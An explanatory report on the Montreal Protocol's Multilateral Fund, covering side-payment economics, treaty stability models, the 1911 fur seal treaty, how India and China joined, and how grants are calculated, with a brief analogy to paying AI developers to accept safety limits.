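# Paying Laggards to Accept Restraint: The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund and Its Lessons for AI Safety Limits

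## What is a side payment, and why would a leader pay others to hold back?

The Montreal Protocol is a treaty, adopted in 1987, under which countries stop making and using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that filters out harmful ultraviolet light. Since a 1990 agreement in London, its richer members have also paid its poorer members to comply, through the Multilateral Fund. Economists call these side payments, meaning transfers of money, technology or other benefits to a party so that it joins or keeps an agreement it would otherwise refuse. By November 2026, the members had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

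The best known of the chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Industry introduced them after 1928 to replace more hazardous materials in home refrigerators. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), by the middle of the century manufacturers were also using them in air conditioners, plastics and aerosols such as hair spray. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere. Sunlight there breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground and causes more cataracts and skin cancers.

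CFCs do almost the same harm wherever on Earth they escape. The United States once produced and consumed about a third of the world's CFCs. An American cut therefore protected people in every other country, while Americans bore the cost.

A country outside the treaty can undo such a cut. If members stop making CFCs, factories elsewhere can expand to meet the remaining demand. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett uses the term "trade leakage" for this shift of output and use to countries that have not joined. A small producer that plans to grow may therefore matter more to the treaty than its current emissions suggest.

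The ozone treaty is an example of a restraint regime, an agreement whose members refrain from an activity that would bring them profit or power because it endangers others. A laggard is a state or company that is behind the leader in a technology or in adopting a limit, and whose refusal to accept the limit would weaken it. The leader can threaten a laggard, ignore it or pay it.

### When a payment suits both sides

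Suppose the members of a restraint regime would together gain 100 if a laggard joined. Joining would cost the laggard 30, but it would also gain 10 from the restraint because it shares the same atmosphere, so its net cost is 20. It will refuse an offer below 20, and the members will refuse to pay more than 100. Any payment between those figures leaves both sides better off than no deal. In general, a payment can work only if it is more than the laggard's net cost of joining and less than the payers' gain.

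The deal creates a surplus of 80, and the size of the payment determines how the two sides split it. The payers keep nearly all of the surplus if they pay 25, and the laggard gets nearly all of it if they pay 95. That wide range leaves the two sides much to disagree about, and a laggard that knows how badly the others want its signature has reason to hold out for a larger payment.

The countries that paid others to protect the ozone layer had much to gain. The United States Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that joining the Montreal Protocol would bring the country $3,575 billion in benefits, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefits would be $1,373 billion. The difference, about $2.2 trillion, is what other countries' restraint was worth to the United States. Only part of that depended on poorer countries, but even a small part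 would pay for a great many factory conversions. Barrett cites the agency's estimates in a study for the Food and Agriculture Organization that ends with the chapter *International environmental agreements reconsidered*.

Barrett used the same estimate to argue that the treaty may have achieved little that self-interest would not have brought about anyway, since the United States stood to gain from cutting even if no other country did. That argument is stronger for the American cuts than for those of a country that expected to lose by joining. A side payment can give such a country a reason to join.

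### Why payers may still fail to pay

The example treated the payers as one party. The deal is harder to reach if they are ten countries that each gain 10 from the laggard's restraint. The laggard still needs at least 20, so no country will buy its restraint alone. If each contributes 3, the laggard receives 30 and every payer comes out 7 ahead. But a country that withholds its 3 while the others pay may come out 10 ahead. Each country would therefore rather let the others pay, and if enough of them withhold, the laggard gets too little and stays out.

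According to Barrett's study for the FAO, countries that value the wildlife in tropical forests could pay the countries where it lives to protect it. But whoever pays also benefits everyone else who values the wildlife, and has no reason to count that benefit when deciding how much to offer.

A model in the FAO study illustrates how much protection is lost when payers act separately. It has *n* identical payers. The cost of each further unit of protection rises at a rate *c*, and its value to the payers falls at a rate *b*. If *a* is the most that anyone could protect, payers acting separately buy *ab*/(*b* + *cn*), whereas a group would buy *ab*/(*b* + *c*). With ten payers, and *b* equal to *c*, payers acting separately buy about 18 per cent of the protection that the group would, and spend about 3 per cent as much money. These percentages depend on the chosen values, but there is a shortfall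 whenever there is more than one payer.

Barrett thinks the ozone payments shifted the problem of cooperation to the payments themselves. Rich countries had a strong interest in cutting their own emissions, but enforcement was needed to keep them paying poor countries enough to make membership attractive.

### Treaties that nobody can enforce

No court can hold a state to a treaty the way it can hold a company to a contract. A country may decline to sign, withdraw after giving notice, or ignore a ruling of the International Court of Justice. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) therefore examines which agreements could survive on their members' interests alone. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving it and no outsider would gain by joining.

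The FAO study models ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country's net benefit is *wQ* − *cq*²/2, where *Q* is the total pollution that all ten prevent, *q* is the country's own contribution, *w* is 10 and *c* is 0.25. Every country benefits from all of *Q* but pays only for its own *q*. Treaty members choose the cuts that maximise their combined net benefit, while each outsider maximises only its own.

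| Countries in the treaty | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | All ten together earn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

The treaty stops growing at three members. A fourth country would earn 5,600 by joining, less than the 6,200 it earns by staying out. If all ten countries joined, their total would rise to 200,000, but any one of them could then earn more by leaving. Barrett found in several versions of the model that when many countries are involved, a self-enforcing treaty either attracts few of them or requires little beyond what they would have done anyway. Large gains from cooperation tend to make the problem worse, because they usually come with a large temptation to leave. Only a severe punishment could offset that temptation, and severe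 punishments hurt the countries that impose them.

The three members could pay a fourth to join, but this would not remove their own existing incentive to leave. Joining would cost the fourth 600 and bring each original member 1,000, so a payment of 200 from each would cover the newcomer's loss. The original members would then earn 5,400 each. But any one of them could leave, shrinking the treaty back to three members, and earn 6,200 as an outsider.

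*Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) shows that members can enlarge a coalition with transfers financed from their own gains, but only with some form of commitment. Transfers can then even bring in every country. In Barrett's ten-country example, suppose five countries bind themselves never to leave. To keep the other five in, they must top up each one's earnings to 32,600, which is what it could earn by staying out alone. That leaves the committed five with 7,400 each, slightly more than the 7,000 they would earn in a treaty of their own. Every country gains, but the committed countries end up with less than a quarter of what the others get, so each country might prefer to be among those paid.

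Barrett doubts that states can bind themselves in this way, because a state can always withdraw from a treaty. He lists Carraro and Siniscalco among the economists who end up "shooting the problem dead" by assuming that they can. Barrett argues that payments alone have almost no effect on what an agreement can achieve if it needs credible threats to hold it together. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. In his account, the threat of these restrictions deterred countries from staying out, and the payments made it fair to use that threat against countries too poor to comply without help.

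Both sides of this dispute accept that money without commitment is not enough, but they disagree about whether anything can supply the commitment. In later work, the answer depends more on how the countries differ and how far ahead they look. Fuentes-Albero and Rubio (2010), in *Can international environmental cooperation be bought?*, found that transfers can buy more cooperation when countries differ more in the damage they suffer. Differences only in the cost of cutting pollution had no important effect. Sakamoto and Traeger (2022), in *Self-enforcing stable sets*, dropped the assumption that countries are short-sighted. In their model, far-sighted countries consider how others would respond if they left, and can form efficient coalitions without an outside enforcer. This result is more hopeful, but it assumes governments have a great deal of foresight.

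### The fur seal treaty of 1911

A much older and smaller treaty, on fur seals, gives a simple example of a side payment. Northern fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific, chiefly the American Pribilof Islands and the Russian Commander Islands, and spend much of their time in the open sea. Hunters on land could pick out the young bachelor males, whose pelts were the most valuable, but hunting at sea, known as pelagic sealing, also killed females. *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, a history by the American oceans agency NOAA, explains that each female shot meant three deaths, because her unborn pup died with her and her nursing pup starved ashore.

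The United States first tried to act alone by declaring the eastern Bering Sea closed to all sealers. Crews from other nations hunted offshore instead, and the herd collapsed from the roughly four million seals that a government naturalist had estimated in 1872. In 1897 the United States, Japan and Russia signed a *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*. It could take effect only if Britain, then responsible for Canada's foreign relations, also joined, and Britain refused.

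In the 1911 *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, the four powers finally agreed to ban pelagic sealing north of the thirtieth parallel, except by indigenous hunters using canoes and no firearms. Canada and Japan were the ones giving something up, because their crews did most of the hunting at sea. In return, each received 15 per cent of the skins the United States took on its islands every year and 15 per cent of Russia's. Japan gave each of the other three 10 per cent of the skins taken from its own smaller herd on Robben Island.

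The United States also advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan, which it would later recover in skins. It guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins a year, or $10,000 in any year when it banned commercial killing, though it could suspend these payments if the herd fell below 100,000. The guarantee mattered almost at once, because in 1912 Congress banned sealing for five years to let the herd recover.

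The arrangement lasted for three decades, and its design helps to explain why. It had only four parties. Any of them could seize an offending vessel on the high seas, and all of them closed their ports to pelagic sealers and their markets to uncertified skins. The payment was a share of the harvest, so Canada and Japan would receive more skins as the herd grew, and would have reduced their own income by hunting at sea. After the first fourteen years, any party could end the treaty for everyone by giving notice, so a member that left could not expect the others to go on conserving seals for its benefit.

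Japan gave that notice in October 1940. Its memorandum, which the American ambassador forwarded to Washington (Grew, 1940, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*), proposed a new agreement that would recognise hunting on the high seas and end the sharing of skins, the payment Japan had received for not hunting there. The treaty lapsed a year later. The same four countries, with Canada now signing for itself, concluded an *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals* (1957), which restored the 15 per cent shares and lasted until 1984.

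### Compliance costs and prizes

The seal treaty and the Multilateral Fund compensate countries for different things. A refrigerator factory that gives up CFCs can keep making refrigerators with another coolant. The fund pays the incremental cost of the change, meaning what the recipient spends to comply beyond what it would have spent anyway. Canada and Japan had no substitute for pelagic sealing. They gave up the hunt itself and received a share of the sealskins in return.

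The value of a prize is harder to establish than the cost of converting a factory, which an engineer can estimate and an auditor can check against the bills. The party giving up the prize knows most about its value and has every reason to exaggerate it. The prize may also be too large to buy out. If the laggard in the earlier example had to give up something worth 150, its net cost would be 140, and the payers, who gain only 100, would not offer enough to persuade it. The temptation to break the agreement also lasts longer. A sealing crew can put to sea again in any season, while a converted factory has little reason to go back to its old coolant once the new equipment is running.

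Artificial intelligence raises the same question because the companies and states building it are also in a race. A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Such a developer might accept a safety limit, which is a binding restriction on training, using or releasing AI systems until stated safety conditions are met. If a laggard refused the limit, it could catch up while the leader waited, and the danger would remain. The leader might therefore do better to pay the laggard to accept the limit too, though no fund exists to make such payments. Part of the laggard's loss would be the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of making an AI system safe rather than merely capable. This part looks like a compliance cost. The rest would be the laggard's chance of taking the lead, which is the main prize in economists'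 models of technology races.

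## How were India and China brought into the ozone treaty?

India and China, the two largest developing countries, stayed out of the Montreal Protocol when governments adopted it in September 1987. The treaty had no fund to attract them at the time. At a meeting in London in June 1990, members offered to pay developing countries' costs and tightened the restrictions on trade with non-members. China joined in June 1991, and India had joined by November 1992. Because members agreed to both measures together, it is hard to tell which one led the two countries to join.

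### What the 1987 treaty offered

The original Montreal Protocol, reproduced in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required members to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Article 5 let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person each year delay every step by ten years, provided they stayed under that ceiling. These are called Article 5 countries.

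After the delay, an Article 5 country would measure its cuts against its average use in 1995 to 1997, or against 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. A country that expanded its use before 1995 would therefore start from a higher baseline. Rich producers could also exceed their production limits by 10 per cent of 1986 output, and later by 15 per cent, to supply these countries. Members promised to "facilitate" aid and access to substitutes but did not specify an amount of money.

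The annual ceiling of 300 grams per person was very loose for a large, poor country. China had about 1.1 billion people and could have used 330,000 tonnes a year without exceeding it. That was more than a third of the world's annual production in the early 1970s. India made about 10,000 tonnes in 1990, or roughly 12 grams per person.

Talbot's 1992 legal commentary, *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, reports estimates from a 1989 United States Senate hearing. If China, India, Brazil and Indonesia joined the treaty and made full use of the exemption, the world's annual CFC production would more than double. If the developing countries outside the treaty came to use CFCs at the rate of rich countries, global use would triple.

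The atmosphere then held about 3 parts per billion of chlorine, and scientists expected the Antarctic ozone hole to close only once the level fell to 2. Even with full compliance worldwide, the 1987 limits would have let chlorine rise to 9 parts per billion by 2050 and 12 by 2100. Above 9, the ozone layer could thin by 4 per cent in the tropics and 12 per cent at high latitudes. Getting India and China to sign the 1987 terms would therefore have done little to protect the ozone layer. The treaty's members needed the two countries to industrialise without using CFCs at all, which would cost far more than getting them to sign those terms.

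### Why India and China stayed out

Both countries had invested in CFCs just as demand was starting to grow rapidly. By 1989 China had twelve plants making them and India had four (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). Fewer than one Chinese family in ten owned a refrigerator. According to Talbot, a CFC refrigerant cost $0.50 a pound in 1987, while a substitute, HFC-134a, was projected to cost $3 a pound in 1994 and also needed new equipment.

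Pfluger quotes a spokesman for China's environment agency as saying that the Chinese would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, because there were so many of them. But the spokesman said China would go on producing the chemicals because the call for modernisation was "so irresistible".

India's objections had more to do with fairness and dependence. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88 per cent of its CFCs. A former senior official in India's environment ministry called it "grossly unfair" to expect poor countries to spend money on a problem that others had created (Tieszen 2010, *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*). The Indian government also feared relying on foreign companies for chemicals it could not make itself. Some of these were HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs but would also have to be phased out within a few decades.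 About two-thirds of India's users of ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal businesses, and the government did not know how to find them all.

At a conference in London in March 1989, China's environment commissioner, Liu Ming-Pu, said that China would not take part in the treaty without support, and proposed a fund that the industrialised countries would pay for.

### The American refusal

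By the spring of 1990, most governments in the talks had accepted the idea of a fund that would add to existing aid. The United States then objected. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the Second Session of the Third Meeting* (1990) describes how one delegation in Geneva that May insisted that any help should come from the World Bank's existing resources and that any further contributions from donors should be voluntary. Every other delegation that spoke on the point disagreed, and the developing countries expressed their "deep dismay".

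UNEP did not name the delegation, but Senator Claiborne Pell identified it as American in The Christian Science Monitor's *CFC Fund Decision Showed Flaws in US Policymaking*. Pell wrote that the fund would cost the United States between $25 million and $75 million over three years, a tiny fraction of the benefits the Environmental Protection Agency expected from the treaty. But the administration worried that if it paid poor countries to protect the ozone layer, they might expect it to pay for global warming too, which would cost much more.

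The refusal lasted five weeks. On 15 June the White House chief of staff, John Sununu, who had led the opposition, announced that the United States would propose a fund. In *Statement by Chief of Staff Sununu* (1990), he listed three criteria for such aid: adequate evidence of what caused the problem, strong evidence that the remedy would work, and reasonable, predictable costs. He also stressed that the fund should set no precedent, and the London agreement later included a clause to that effect.

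One official explained the reversal by telling the Associated Press that without help China and India would refuse to sign the strengthened treaty, according to the Roanoke Times (1990). Washington Monthly's *Beating Around the Bush Part II* (2015) adds that Secretary of State James Baker warned President Bush about the damage to relations with European allies. Chemical executives had also urged Bush to support the fund, which would in effect give countries such as India money to buy new American products.

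The head of the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that American industry had by then spent some $3 billion on research into substitutes. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows, writing while the administration still opposed the fund, expected much of the fund's money to go promptly to Du Pont, the American chemical company. She called the developing countries' demand "environmental blackmail", but thought the price was low and the countries needed the money.

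### The London bargain

The members met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990 and agreed to end CFC production and consumption by 2000, with ten more years for Article 5 countries. They also agreed the London Amendment to the treaty, which created the Multilateral Fund. UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) contains the terms. The fund would have $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and up to $80 million more as other countries joined. It opened on an interim basis in January 1991 so that recipients did not have to wait for the amendment to enter into force.

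The extra $80 million was understood to be for China and India. Talbot reports that it depended on the two countries, and Tieszen that they had made their ratification conditional on it. Britain similarly pledged at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers joined. The members divided the cost by the scale they used for United Nations dues, with a ceiling of 25 per cent for any one country, which only the United States reached.

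Even $240 million fell far short of what the two countries expected to need. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, complained that her country's allocation of $40 million would cover little of a possible $600 million bill. Tieszen cites even higher initial estimates of $1.4 billion for China and almost $2 billion for India.

The longer-term promise was more valuable than the initial $240 million. The new Article 10 required the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, with contributions additional to other aid. The commitment therefore had no fixed total, although the payers had a say in its size because the costs had to be "agreed".

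A country that closes its CFC plants relying on such a promise risks the payers stopping payment once the plants are gone. The developing countries wanted protection against this. A proposal in UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) would have made their obligations "subject to" financial assistance and technology transfer. The final wording was softer, stating that their compliance "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial cooperation" and of the transfer of technology.

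The softer wording came with a procedure for Article 5 countries that had taken all practicable steps but still could not comply because the aid was inadequate. Such a country could notify the treaty's secretariat, and the members would consider its case at their next meeting. They could not use the non-compliance procedure against it until they had done so. A late payment alone did not excuse recipients from complying, but the procedure made it harder for the payers to punish them for a failure that the payers had caused.

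Technology was harder to settle. The members agreed to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions", but the industrialised countries refused to give up patent rights. Western companies proposed joint ventures to make substitutes in India. Du Pont's terms were control of the technology and safety standards, plus compensation.

At the end of the meeting, India's representative said the new text met many of her country's concerns and that she would recommend it to her government. China's representative made a similar promise.

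### Restrictions on trade with outsiders

The London Amendment tightened the 1987 treaty's restrictions on trade with countries that had not joined. The original text required only Article 5 members to stop exporting the controlled chemicals to those countries in 1993, and the amendment extended that ban to every member. The table sets out the rules for CFCs and halons, the related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

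| What members had to do | When | Outsiders with most to lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban imports of the chemicals from outsiders | From 1 January 1990 | Countries that sold CFCs abroad |
| Ban exports of the chemicals to outsiders | From 1 January 1993 | Countries with no CFC plants of their own |
| Ban imports of listed products containing the chemicals | Within a year of the product list taking effect; members adopted the list in June 1991 | Exporters of goods such as refrigerators |
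| Consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them | Decision on feasibility due by 1 January 1994 | Exporters of electronics cleaned with CFC solvents |

A country outside the treaty could avoid the import bans if the members found that it was obeying the treaty's limits. But it had to meet the limits for rich countries, because only members could claim the ten-year delay. A developing country that stayed out therefore had to give up either its trade with members or the delay.

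India and China could make their own CFCs, so the export ban threatened them less than it threatened a small country that imported all its supplies. They had more to fear as sellers, and the danger grew as each country that joined closed another market to them. At the time of the London meeting, members accounted for more than 90 per cent of the world's production and consumption of the chemicals.

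### The two accessions

China deposited its instrument of accession on 14 June 1991, five days before the treaty's members met in Nairobi. UNEP's *Report of the Third Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991) shows that the members responded by adding $40 million to the fund, bringing its three-year total to $200 million. India attended the meeting but had not yet joined the treaty.

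The attendance list in UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* confirms that India was a member by November 1992. The members then set contributions for 1993 at $113.34 million, according to UNEP's *Decision IV/18*. This was $40 million more than they had planned in Nairobi and brought the three-year total to $240 million. A British minister used the same figure in Parliament the following month (Hansard, 1992). The members had thus added half of the conditional money after China joined and the other half after India did.

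Pfluger dates both countries' signatures to June 1990, one day apart, but their delegates in London only promised to recommend the treaty at home. The dates matter because India held out up to seventeen months longer than China on the same terms.

### Did money or trade pressure bring them in?

India and China refused to join the treaty before there was a fund, bargained over its size and joined once it existed, as we would expect if money was decisive. Zhao and Ortolano write in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that the fund played "a key role" in China's decision to ratify, and Tieszen reports that they considered it the dominant incentive.

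The fund had received very little money by then, however. In April 1991 the United States had paid only $1 million of the $13.5 million it owed for the year, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). When China joined, the fund had received a total of $12.7 million to cover every developing country in the treaty. China must have been relying on the promise of future payments. It had some reason to trust that promise, since the paying countries had just accepted a clause that would weaken their position if they failed to pay.

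If trade pressure was decisive, India and China should have joined as the bans approached, with or without a fund. Neither had joined a year after the first ban took effect in January 1990. But heavier restrictions were still to come, and India joined before the export ban of January 1993. A government looking ahead in 1991 or 1992 could see its markets closing. Duncan Brack concluded in a 1996 study that the treaty's trade provisions had contributed significantly to attracting signatories.

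South Korea's case hints at what such pressure might do by itself. The country was still outside the treaty in June 1991 and had invested heavily in making CFCs. Its delegation in Nairobi said that drastic cuts could cause serious unemployment, but that the country had passed legislation to control the chemicals and would implement it. South Korea hoped for technology and money in return but had secured neither. Its delegation gave environmental concern as the motive, so the case is weak evidence for the trade explanation. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that developing countries would act only if others paid them first.

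Pfluger concludes that side payments mattered most for both countries and that the threat of sanctions helped, particularly with India. His own evidence, however, suggests that China was more exposed to trade pressure than India, which had only begun to open its economy. Chinese refrigerator makers felt that pressure because they earned substantial export revenue and needed access to members' markets. The fund, rather than trade pressure, gave Chinese foam producers their reason to convert, since they sold mainly at home, where no customer was demanding a change.

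India may have been more exposed as a seller of the chemicals themselves. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* (1995) describes a later dispute over Indian exports of refrigerants to other developing countries. If India had stayed outside the treaty, it would have lost each of those customers that joined. It is uncertain whether this influenced the government in 1992.

From 1987 to 1990 the treaty had trade restrictions but no fund, and India and China stayed out. The threat of trade bans had therefore not been enough by 1990, although the full set of restrictions might have worked by 1993. The treaty never had a fund without trade restrictions, so nothing in the record shows that money would have been enough without the threat. Barrett's account, in which the trade threat was the deterrent and the payments made it fair, fits these facts about as well as Pfluger's does.

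### Substitutes, companies and politics at home

India and China both said that they needed the new technology as well as money. Both joined even though the patent holders did not give way, which suggests that access to the technology was not decisive. The fund may explain why they joined. Its eligible expenses included patents, designs and royalties, so recipients could use the payers' money to buy what the companies would not give away. This lowered the cost of dependence but did not remove India's fear of it.

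The companies' interests help explain why the United States paid, but they explain much less about why India and China accepted. A Chinese or Indian manufacturer had nothing to gain from buying a more expensive coolant from Du Pont unless someone else covered the difference.

Money and trade rules also cannot explain why India took so much longer, since both countries faced the same terms. Differences in their exports and domestic politics probably explain the delay. China's environment agency was weak and short of resources, and it stood to gain staff training and greater authority from running the fund's projects. Chinese scientists had pressed for action on ozone since the mid-1980s, and the government wanted to appear responsible abroad. India's environment ministry expected the phase-out to be costly, difficult and unpopular. Its scientists preferred to work on local pollution, and many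 small firms expected to go bankrupt. Gandhi's critics at home thought she should have extracted more from the rich countries. Because joining had so little support inside India, pressure and inducements from abroad must have mattered more there than in China.

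## How does the Multilateral Fund set its payments and check that they are earned?

The London agreement committed rich countries to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs" but left the amounts to be settled. The Multilateral Fund sets and checks its payments in a repeating cycle. Every three years, experts estimate how much developing countries will need, the treaty's members set a budget and the richer members contribute. Each recipient country draws up a national plan. An international agency helps it propose projects, and the fund's Executive Committee decides which to approve and how much to pay for each. The agency then oversees the work, and the result is checked. Under the multi-year agreements now in use, a country that fails the check does not get its next instalment.

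### Who sets the price

Fourteen countries sit on the Executive Committee, seven developed and seven developing. They decide by consensus when they can. Otherwise a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. If all fourteen vote, a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four from each group. Any four countries from the same group can therefore block a decision.

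Both sides had reason to want this rule. Kelly (2004), in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, an evaluation for the World Bank, counted 130 Article 5 countries among the treaty's 187 members. If every member had an equal vote on spending, the recipients could outvote the countries that pay. At the World Bank, where the United States had wanted to keep the money, votes depend largely on how much capital a country has put in, so the payers would have dominated. Whoever controlled the committee would also control the price. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund* (1999), a case study of the fund's development, calls the recipients' equal voting power "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations".

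A dispute over loans shows how the rule works in practice. The United States, the largest contributor, could not impose its idea on the committee. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999), the United States presented a paper that March on using cheap loans as well as grants. One concern was that loans would add to the debts of countries already in economic crisis. By July the committee was discussing Canadian proposals that no government should have to take on extra official debt, and that any repayments should be spent in the same country. In November the committee still had no agreed policy and asked the treaty's full membership for guidance.

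### From an estimate to a budget

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) is a group of experts that advises the treaty's members. Before each replenishment, the decision made every three years on the fund's budget, it estimates how much money Article 5 countries need to comply. TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) describes the method. For each country, the panel calculates how far use must fall to meet the coming limits, subtracts cuts the fund has already agreed to pay for, and multiplies the rest by a cost per kilogram for each industry. It then adds instalments already promised, the cost of preparing and verifying projects, and the running costs of the fund and its agencies.

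The funding estimate depends heavily on the cost per kilogram. Members told the panel to consider both the actual costs of past projects and the maximum prices the committee allows in its 2026 estimate. For the remaining users of HCFCs, the estimate over three years was $428 million using past costs and $549 million using the maximum prices.

According to the Multilateral Fund, the members use the panel's report when they set the budget but choose the figure themselves. The budget includes money left over from the previous period, which made up $55 million of the $510 million for 1994 to 1996. Developed countries still split the cost of new contributions by the United Nations scale, but no country's share can now exceed 22 per cent. A country can pay in cash or promissory notes, and can cover part of its share by running projects of its own.

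Not every country paid on time. By late November 1999 the fund had received $858 million, or 87 per cent, of the $983 million pledged for 1991 to 1998, but only 41 per cent of contributions for 1999.

Late payment affected the recipients' plans. Zhao and Ortolano report that in December 1994 the committee was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Chinese officials wanted to phase out the chemicals before the deadlines, partly because they feared that rich countries would lose interest in the treaty and stop paying, and partly because they expected an early phase-out to cost less. Doubts about future payments seem to have sped up China's compliance, though a country with less capacity to act might have waited for the money.

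### From a national plan to a project

A country normally needs a country programme before it can receive money for converting factories. This plan describes who makes and uses the chemicals, compares possible substitutes, and sets out a timetable and the laws needed to enforce it. China began drafting its programme in 1991. Its cabinet, the State Council, approved the final version in January 1993, and the Executive Committee approved it two months later.

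Kelly cites a 1993 World Bank review that found governments had little commitment to the policies in some early programmes. In 1995, an outside evaluation by the Danish consultancy COWI linked this lack of commitment to costly delays in approving and carrying out projects.

The country works with one of four implementing agencies: the World Bank, the UN Development Programme, the UN Industrial Development Organization or UNEP. Donor governments can also run projects directly. The agency submits a proposal, the fund's secretariat in Montreal reviews its costs, and the committee approves, changes or rejects it. In 1999 the secretariat reviewed about 760 proposals and the committee approved 606 projects and activities.

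The money goes to the agency, which releases it as the work proceeds and charges a fee. TEAP assumes these fees average 9.6 per cent. Under rules from 1999, a firm whose project failed could not reapply if it had gone bankrupt or passed to an owner in a developed country. A firm that had cancelled for other reasons, such as long delays, had to wait two years and could not get more than the original grant.

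### How the committee calculates a grant

The calculation of a factory's incremental cost has two parts:

Incremental cost = (capital cost of conversion − upgrades) + (extra operating costs − savings)

Capital costs include new equipment, redesign, training, patents and royalties. The committee excludes improvements unrelated to the chemical, such as a larger production line. Operating costs arise when the substitute costs more than the old chemical or the product needs different parts. The fund covers these for a limited period that varies by industry, and deducts any savings the new process brings. Kelly notes that the method is meant to leave the firm's costs and prices unchanged.

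The committee also sets a separate ceiling in dollars per kilogram for each industry, because costs differ too much for a single ceiling to work. If a conversion costs more than the ceiling, the firm normally has to pay the rest. The averages below come from the projects the committee approved in 1999, as UNEP reported them. The tonnes are weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys compared with CFC-11, a common CFC.

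| Industry | Approved, $ million | Weighted tonnes to be eliminated | Dollars per kilogram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halons | 13.6 | 11,003 | 1.24 |
| Aerosols | 1.7 | 506 | 3.33 |
| Foam | 60.2 | 8,063 | 7.47 |
| Refrigeration | 43.6 | 3,559 | 12.24 |
| Solvents | 4.9 | 287 | 17.00 |

Halons look especially cheap because one kilogram destroys several times as much ozone as a kilogram of CFC-11, so it counts as several kilograms.

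In this hypothetical example, a plant makes 50,000 refrigerators a year and uses 50 tonnes of CFCs, some as the coolant and some to blow the insulating foam. Investors from a developed country own 20 per cent of it. The new materials add $2.50 to the cost of each refrigerator, but the new process saves $1. The fund covers operating costs for two years and has a ceiling of $12 per kilogram.

| Step | Amount |
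| --- | --- |
| Equipment, redesign and training | $560,000 |
| Less the part that pays for a larger production line | −$60,000 |
| Extra materials for two years (100,000 × $2.50) | +$250,000 |
| Less savings for two years (100,000 × $1) | −$100,000 |
| **Incremental cost, or $13 per kilogram** | **$650,000** |
| Reduction to the ceiling of $12 per kilogram | −$50,000 |
| Less 20 per cent for foreign ownership | −$120,000 |
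| **Grant** | **$480,000** |

The grant covers about three-quarters of the incremental cost. The owners pay the remaining $170,000, plus $60,000 for the larger line. After two years they also bear the extra $1.50 per refrigerator, or $75,000 a year, unless the substitute gets cheaper or they can raise their prices. Raising prices is easier if their competitors have to convert too.

Because the ceiling is set per kilogram, a firm can gain by overstating how much of the chemical it uses. In the example, overstating use by one tonne would raise the maximum grant by $12,000 before the deduction for foreign ownership. The committee therefore required foam manufacturers to open their records to the agencies. It also capped their claims for chemicals that evaporated during production at 10 per cent of what they had bought and used. For workshops that assembled and serviced cooling equipment, it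 asked the agencies to provide three years of data on purchases and use where possible.

### Rules against overpayment

A fund that pays factories to stop using a chemical can encourage people to build more factories that use it. The committee's main defence is a cut-off date, after which new capacity does not qualify for money. For CFCs the date was 25 July 1995. For HCFCs it was 21 September 2007, the day members agreed to bring forward the phase-out. For HFCs it is 1 January 2020 in most Article 5 countries and 1 January 2024 in the ten with later deadlines, including India.

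The cut-off still left countries a reason to expand. The baseline for CFCs was average use in 1995 to 1997, so a factory built in 1996 could raise the national limit even though its owner would get nothing for converting it.

The committee reduces a grant in proportion to the share of the company that investors from developed countries own. Otherwise the fund would subsidise companies whose owners could pay for themselves. TEAP usually does not know who owns each factory, so it takes 15 per cent off its estimates for manufacturing. The committee also reduces grants to factories that export a large share of their output to developed countries, since the fund exists to help developing countries meet their own needs.

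Other rules prevent the fund from paying twice for the same cut. Each country agrees on a starting figure for the amount that the fund may help it eliminate, and every approved project reduces the remaining amount. A country that accepts money for a complete phase-out of HCFCs cannot claim any more for them. If it later decides to keep a small amount for servicing old equipment, as the treaty allows, its targets may change, but it receives the same funding.

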